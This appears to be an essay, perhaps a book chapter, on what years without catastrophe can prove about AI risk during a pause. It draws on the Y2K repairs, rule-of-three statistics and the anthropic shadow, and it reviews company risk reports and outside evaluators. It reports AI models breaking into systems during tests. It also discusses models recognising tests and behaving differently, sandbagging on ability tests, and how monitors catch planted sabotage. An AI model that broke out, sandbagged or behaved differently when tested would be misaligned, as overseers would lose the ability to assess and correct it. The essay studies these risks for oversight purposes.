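Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost of fixing them range from about $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion. When 2000 came, there were only scattered failures. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites stopped working for hours and took days to recover fully. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May, and 154 of them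 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The Y2K repair effort had something like a control group. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States or Britain, as did many small businesses and schools, yet few of them had serious problems. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that people could have fixed many systems more cheaply after they failed.

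The comparison is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it does not show that the whole effort was wasted. Some of the less prepared countries depended less on computers. They also used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, and because they started late, they could learn from others which systems were likely to fail. Programmers could confirm that the fault was real by setting a test computer's clock to 2000 and watching an unrepaired program go wrong. People still disagree about how many of the repairs were worth making in advance.

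A pause on superintelligence would have no control group. If one country paused and another carried on until its AI killed everyone, the people in the country that paused would die too. Since both countries would always share the same fate, nobody could compare them to find out whether pausing had helped.

### What a quiet period proves

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a month, there is a 79% chance of getting through two years without one. If the risk is 0.1% a month, the chance is 98%. Two years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.24 (98/79). Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should then be 55% confident in the lower one.

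| Quiet period | Probability at 1% a month | Probability at 0.1% a month | Factor favouring 0.1% | Confidence in 0.1%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 79% | 98% | 1.24 | 55% |
| 5 years | 55% | 94% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 10 years | 30% | 89% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 20 years | 9% | 79% | 8.8 | 90% |

If an event has not happened in n trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the largest probability that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no events. If each month is a trial, two years without an event show only that the risk is below about 12.5% a month. Showing that it is below 1% would take 25 years, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 250.

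These calculations assume that the risk stays the same, but AI systems change every few months. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the total chance of catastrophe is 75%, but about three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The first 15 months would pass without a catastrophe about 70% of the time.

A record may also show few incidents because nobody has searched it properly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's July search for break-ins by its models missed some test runs that had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

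Nobody knew about this break-in when METR assessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 early in 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The break-in happened during a test, so it does not change that record of public use. But weeks of public use are better evidence about frequent, visible failures than about rare or hidden sabotage.

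Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. If the search would have caught every case, then by the rule of three, anything worse happens in fewer than about 1 in 160 million such transcripts. If it would have caught only one in ten, the limit is about 1 in 16 million. Both limits apply only to the models and tasks in those transcripts, and many of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do serious harm.

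### The survivor's problem

Nobody observes a history in which everyone died. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. "Anthropic" here comes from the Greek word for human and doesn't refer to the company.

Let P be the probability that some kind of catastrophe happens in a given period, and Q the probability that there are observers afterwards if it does. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe is:

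PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is about 9%. Survivors who mistook it for the true rate would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, so does the share, however large P is. Ćirković and his co-authors wrote about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. If the argument also holds for AI, two quiet years are no evidence of safety, because everyone able to look back on them would find they had been quiet.

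The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that survival can be evidence even when the survivor could not have observed any other result. A prisoner faces fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. He has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the historical record does not need correcting for the anthropic shadow. A short calculation supports him. If a catastrophe has probability P and observers survive it with probability Q, the probability that observers survive overall is 1 − P + PQ. If they do, the probability that they find no catastrophe in their past is (1 − P)/(1 − P + PQ). Multiplying the two gives 1 − P, the same value that someone unaware of the anthropic shadow would use. Survivors are less likely to find catastrophes in their past, but their survival is evidence that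 catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel.

A defender can reply that people should not count their own existence as evidence, because they had no expectations before they existed. This may have some force for an asteroid that struck before humans evolved, but it has little force for a pause, because people alive at the start can write down their estimated chance of surviving it. The dispute also matters little in practice, because two quiet years favour the lower risk by a factor of only 1.24 if Thomas is right, and not at all if he is wrong.

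### Unable, unwilling or stopped?

Even if people were sure that the risk had been low, they would still need to know why. An AI system might do no serious harm because it is unable to, because it does not try to, or because safeguards stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers all three. The company considers its models unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. If they did have such misalignment, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

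Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report.

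The reason matters because abilities grow. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of trying if it can, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is 0.1%. If its successor is certainly able to cause one and nothing else changes, the risk is 10%. The first model's good record would be almost no evidence about how safe its successor is.

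A pause on capabilities could mislead people in the same way. It keeps models too weak to do the worst kinds of harm, so people should expect to see none of that harm even if alignment research has achieved nothing. Before ending the pause, they need evidence about how stronger models would behave.

### What people can judge beforehand

The AI Futures Project argues that assessors have to estimate existential risk in advance, because a single failure could be irreversible. Its proposed risk cap would use a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. A government could then judge an intervention by how much it lowered this average, whatever happened afterwards.

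Assessors would first have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. An AI takeover would probably involve many steps, and if assessors wait to call it a takeover until a billion people have died, governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful, but it may be harder to agree on and is still somewhat vague.

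Any such estimate would be subjective. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI research might suddenly accelerate.

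Assessors can at least show how well they predict more frequent events. Suppose an assessor gives each of three companies a 10% chance of a serious containment failure each month. That implies an average of 3.6 failures a year across the three. If there were ten, the assessor was almost certainly too optimistic, because the chance of that many would be less than 1% if the forecast were right. That would be a reason to find another assessor, though even a good record on small incidents would not prove good judgement about a takeover.

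Near misses can help show whether an intervention worked, and they avoid the survivor's problem because people live to study them. But if fewer are reported, AI may have become safer or companies may be looking less carefully. Companies also have an interest in how people interpret near misses. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this claim, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

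People can test safeguards without waiting for an accident, much as programmers tested for the year 2000 problem by setting computer clocks forward. A company could instruct a model to attempt sabotage 1,000 times in a copy of its systems. If the monitors caught every attempt, the company could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that they miss fewer than 0.3% of attempts of that kind. A few weeks of such testing could provide better evidence about a safeguard than decades without a disaster.

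An AI model may recognise such tests and behave differently, a weakness the clock test did not have. METR had this concern about Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6. A company could also train its models to underperform on tests of ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on the tested tasks. But a more capable model may find a form of sabotage that no tester has imagined.

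### Pressure on the assessors

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions after the company gave them feedback. But a right to block publication can influence an assessment even if the company never uses it, because evaluators who know about it may write more cautiously from the start.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who wants to slow the race. METR could describe in general terms how its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but outsiders still had to trust its judgement, and METR thought much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

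Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. This would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

Averaging several estimates helps only if the company does not choose who makes them. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 4%, the average is about 1.8%, above a 1% cap. If the company can drop the assessor who gave 4%, the average falls to 0.75% and the company passes. A government could appoint the assessors, but it might have its own reasons for wanting a high or low estimate.

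### Who would decide that a pause can end?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roussel and colleagues report that it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and that people can control the result, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The passage they quote does not define either condition or name anyone to certify that it has been met.

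There is currently no scientific consensus. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But it is unclear how many of them would have to change their minds, or how small the danger would have to become. In the earlier example of the impersonal view, the best launch risk was 0.9% or 8.7%, depending on the background danger. Scientists could therefore agree about the risk of a launch and still disagree about whether it was safe enough.

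Requiring broader agreement makes experts less likely to approve a dangerous system but more likely to reject a safe one. Suppose five experts each have an 80% chance of judging a system correctly, independently of the others. If at least three have to approve, they pass a dangerous system 6% of the time and reject a safe one 6% of the time. If all five have to approve, they pass a dangerous system only 0.03% of the time but reject a safe one 67% of the time. If Irving is right that the basic disagreements about AI will last, a prohibition that ends only with consensus could easily become permanent.

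A suitable judge is also hard to find. Developers know the most about their systems but profit from a favourable verdict. The academics who contribute to the International AI Safety Report are more independent but see much less of what happens inside companies. The best arrangement is probably for evaluators with inside access to publish the evidence, a wider group of scientists to estimate the remaining risk, and governments to decide whether to accept it. That decision should not fall to the scientists because they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should face.

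Public support is easier to measure, but it is weak evidence of safety. In polls that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polls don't show what would persuade people to stop waiting, and they leave out the rest of the world, whose consent Haggstrom also wants. Support may also change because of the preparedness paradox: if a pause prevents harm for several years, people may decide that the danger was exaggerated and support a launch. Governments should therefore seek public approval only after scientists have assessed the risk, and explain why several years without harm don't prove that a launch would be safe.

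More specific conditions would be easier to certify. For example, governments could end a pause once monitors caught a stated share of planted sabotage, the assessors' average estimate fell below a limit, and investigators had explained every serious incident. But officials would have to choose these tests before seeing the systems they were meant for, and would probably need to revise them. Each time, companies could press for easier tests and opponents of AI for tests that no system would pass.
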